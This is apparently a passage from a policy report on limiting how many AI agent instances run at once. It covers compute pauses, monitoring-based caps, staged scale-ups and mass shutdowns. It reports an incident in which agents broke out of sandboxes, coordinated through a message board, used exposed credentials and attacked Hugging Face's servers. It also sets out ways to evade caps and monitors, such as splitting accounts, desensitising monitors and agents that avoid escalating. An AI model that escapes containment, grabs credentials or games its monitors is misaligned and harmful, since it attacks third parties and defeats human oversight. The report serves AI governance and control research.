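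Other proposals would restrict models instead of copies. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. Such a rule would allow no instances of a blocked model but any number of instances of a model below the thresholds.

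Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that slowing down in one country isn't enough, because making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the United States' lead over China. Lifland recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible while negotiating an international slowdown. Since agents now do part of that research, a treaty to slow it would need to limit inference as well as training. If the treaty restricted only large training runs, a country could still use millions of existing agents to develop better algorithms.

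### Pauses by Anthropic and OpenAI

Amodei announced one limit on inference in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve later ones, as Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. This caps the number of instances at zero, but only for that model and that purpose. After the 14 days, the company can run as many as its chips allow.

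Amodei has proposed that AI companies wait 60 to 90 days before their researchers use a new model, which he calls "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the idea in the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays are longer than the waits, presumably because the wait applies to every new model. But they are far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If a company finished a new model every 60 days, a 60-day wait would keep its researchers about one model behind without reducing the number of agents working for them.

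OpenAI's pauses in July 2026 were responses to problems. The first lasted only until the company rebuilt its package store, and the message board behind the Hugging Face attack appeared the day after the tests resumed. The second pause began only after the attack.

Anthropic's wait has the advantage of not depending on anyone noticing a problem first. But the OpenAI case shows the risk of ending a pause on a set date or when a server works again. A safer rule would keep the instances off until reviewers had explained what went wrong or, for a new model, until they had finished a stated list of tests.

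### Objections to a cap

The easiest way around a cap is to make each copy do more. Five hundred copies writing 100 tokens a second produce as much text as 1,000 writing 50. At ordinary speeds the operator loses almost no output by doing this, though at the extreme, as in Dean's example, most of it is lost. A cap slightly below current use would therefore achieve little, while one far below it would cut output sharply. Limiting tokens instead would account for faster copies but not for larger models, since a better model can do more with the same number of tokens.

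Customers can also split their work between accounts. At Start-level limits, 12 accounts would have a high enough combined token rate for the 1,000-agent Fermat run. But the run's output would cost about $80,000, so the $500 spending caps would require at least 160 accounts. Two limits of different kinds are therefore harder to evade than one. Anthropic also gives some new customers lower limits until they have built up a history. Criminals who can pass identity checks automatically or steal other customers' keys will still evade these limits. A developer's internal use is easier to limit because it all runs on chips that the developer controls.

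No provider can limit copies of an open model that somebody runs privately, but those copies still need chips. At the benchmark figure of 57.5 agents per GB300 chip, a million agents would take about 17,400 chips, and a government can find a data centre of that size. A gang with a single rack could run about 4,100 agents unnoticed. A national cap could therefore plausibly prevent anyone from secretly running millions of agents, but not thousands.

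A cap could severely slow some work. OpenAI used up to 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. If speed rises in proportion to the number of agents, the same work would have taken 37 days under a cap of 1,000 and about ten years under a cap at Davenport's figure of ten. If speed rises only with the square root of the number, ten agents would have needed about four months. A law could exempt work done in isolated sandboxes with a checkable result, such as the Fermat run. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face had also started out in sandboxes, so the safety of the exemption would depend on how well the sandboxes contained the agents.

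Any cap would also be arbitrary, because nothing changes between the 1,000th agent and the 1,001st. Training thresholds are arbitrary too (the EU's is 10²⁵ operations and California's is 10²⁶), but legislators tolerate this because exceeding them brings extra duties, not a ban. A limit on instances would likewise do less damage if exceeding it triggered a report or a review instead of being prohibited. The limit would also need regular updates, because the number of agents that the world's chips can run grew 4.6-fold in a year. At that rate, a cap equal to a company's full capacity one year might allow only about a fifth of its capacity the next.

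### Four ways to design a limit

| Design | Danger it addresses best | Who could enforce it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of instances | Runaway loops and very large groups | Agent software, model providers | Faster copies, split accounts, agents that take turns |
| A limit on tokens or computing power for one purpose | AI research that moves too fast to oversee | Developers, with evaluators checking from inside | Mislabelled work, gains in efficiency |
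| A limit tied to monitoring capacity | Misbehaviour that nobody reviews | Developers and agent operators, with outside tests of their monitors | Monitors that raise too few alarms |
| Staged increases after review | Faults that small tests miss | Developers, evaluators or a regulator | Reviews that become a formality |

**A fixed cap** limits how many agents run at once, but many more can take part over time. If OpenAI had allowed only 100 agents at once and each had run for half a day, about 200 could have run each day, or 1,200 over the six days for which the investigators counted the board's users. Messages stay on a board after the agents that wrote them have finished, so later agents could have continued the work. The cap would have slowed the group down and made it easier to watch, but a limit on shared storage would have addressed this more directly.

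A fixed cap on instances should also exclude monitors. If a company may run 1,000 instances and its AI monitors count toward that total, each monitor it adds leaves room for one fewer agent, which gives the company a reason to monitor less. Fixed caps work well in products like Codex, where they stop a runaway increase in instances and the user can change them.

**A limit on one purpose** fits AI research better, because total effort matters there more than the number of copies. But the limit would miss most of the effect if it covered the computing power for AI researchers and not the computing power for experiments. In the rough research model from the section on large teams, cutting the computing power for AI researchers to a tenth would slow progress by about a quarter, while the same cut to experiments would slow it to a fifth of its speed.

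Developers would also have to decide what counts as research. An agent that fixes a fault in the company's training software is doing maintenance, but it also helps to build the next model. A fixed budget would also allow more research each year. Ansari reports that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by roughly a factor of three a year, and that inference is improving even faster. To hold research effort constant, a regulator would have to cut the budget by at least that factor every year, which companies would resist.

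**A limit tied to monitoring capacity** turns the earlier formula for reviewers around:

*agents allowed = reviewers ÷ (actions per hour × false-alarm rate × hours per alarm)*

Basing the limit on how much work a company can check makes the number less arbitrary. It also means that a company gains nothing by speeding up its agents, because if it doubled their speed, it could run only half as many. Anthropic's *parallel sessions and subagents* similarly suggests that developers start with two or three sessions and add more only while they can keep up with the review.

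The rule's weakness is that a company could double its allowance by making its monitor less sensitive, so that it raised half as many false alarms. The rule would need a second requirement, for instance that the monitor catch 90% of the problems that outside testers plant. The escalation limit that Blycha and colleagues propose has a similar flaw, because a group of agents that stopped asking for decisions would stay under it.

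**Staged increases** let a company run more instances once it has reviewed a smaller number. If *n* sessions pass without a serious fault, the true rate is probably below 3 ÷ *n*, because a rate *p* of that size gives (1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ 5%. If the next stage has *k* times as many sessions, the company should then expect at most about

*(3 ÷ n) × (k × n) = 3k*

serious faults. Doubling exposes it to about six and a tenfold increase to about 30, whatever the starting size. Going from 1,000 sessions to a million takes ten doublings or three tenfold steps, so with a week's review after each, caution would cost about seven weeks. The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every fault and that agents behave the same way in larger groups. The second assumption is the doubtful one, but stages help there too, because a message board with 50 agents is easier to deal with than one with 1,200.

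Anthropic already applies an automatic version, called a ramp limit, to its customers. Each minute, a customer's use of a model can rise above its recent peak by no more than a set step. This prevents surges, but no person reviews anything between steps. With a step of 10,000 tokens a minute, a customer could go from no use to the Scale limit of 800,000 in 80 minutes.

The United States has ruled out mandatory licensing or preclearance for new models, according to Blycha and colleagues, so a government that wanted to approve each stage in advance would find little support there. Reviews by the evaluators who already work inside Anthropic and OpenAI would be easier to start, but the evaluators would need the power to refuse approval, which neither company's announced arrangements give them.

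### Stopping instances above the limit

The least disruptive way to get below a limit is to refuse new sessions and let existing ones finish. Suppose the service in the first section's example has to cut its sessions from 60,000 to 30,000. If session lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 minutes, half of the sessions will have ended after about 21 minutes, and the service will have turned away about 42,000 new ones. Real sessions can stay open for days, so an operator would need a deadline for the last few.

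A company that needs a faster result can throttle, suspend or terminate an account, all of which Anthropic's usage policy allows. Throttling only delays requests to the model, so a program that an agent has already started may keep running on the customer's machine. Similarly, according to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a stopped workflow stays on screen while any of its agents' processes are still active, and the user may have to stop it again. Turning workflows off for a whole organisation doesn't end a run already in progress.

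Blycha and colleagues' scheme would handle large groups better, because each sub-agent's credential derives from that of the agent that created it. Revoking the lead agent's credential would remove the authority of every agent below it in one step. Revocation wouldn't affect passwords the agents had obtained elsewhere, like the exposed credentials that agents found in the Hugging Face attack.

Ending many tasks at once is also risky. If a company stops 60,000 sessions and 1% of them are partway through a change that breaks something if interrupted, such as moving a database, it has 600 repairs to make at once. At half an hour each, they would take 300 hours. Restarting the tasks can cause more damage. When Claude Code restarts a stalled agent, the new attempt has no record of the old one, but any files the old one changed stay changed. An agent that had sent a payment just before it stopped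 might send it again.

A mass restart also takes a lot of computation. By default, the stored context of Claude Code's workflow agents lasts five minutes. If 60,000 sessions with 27,000 tokens of context each restarted after a longer stop, the servers would have to reprocess 1.6 billion tokens before the agents could continue. Operators should restart sessions in stages, and only after the old ones have ended. Claude Code blocks a workflow from relaunching until then, so that two copies of the same agent can't run side by side.

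In an emergency, these drawbacks may be worth accepting. The operator should keep its monitors running and save each agent's context before ending the session, because investigators will need the records. It can first cut off the agents' network access and permission to change files, which stops most of the harm while people decide which sessions to end. These steps don't stop code that agents have left on other people's computers. OpenAI could end every session on its own chips, but whatever its agents had started on Hugging Face's 41 servers could have kept running until Hugging Face removed it.
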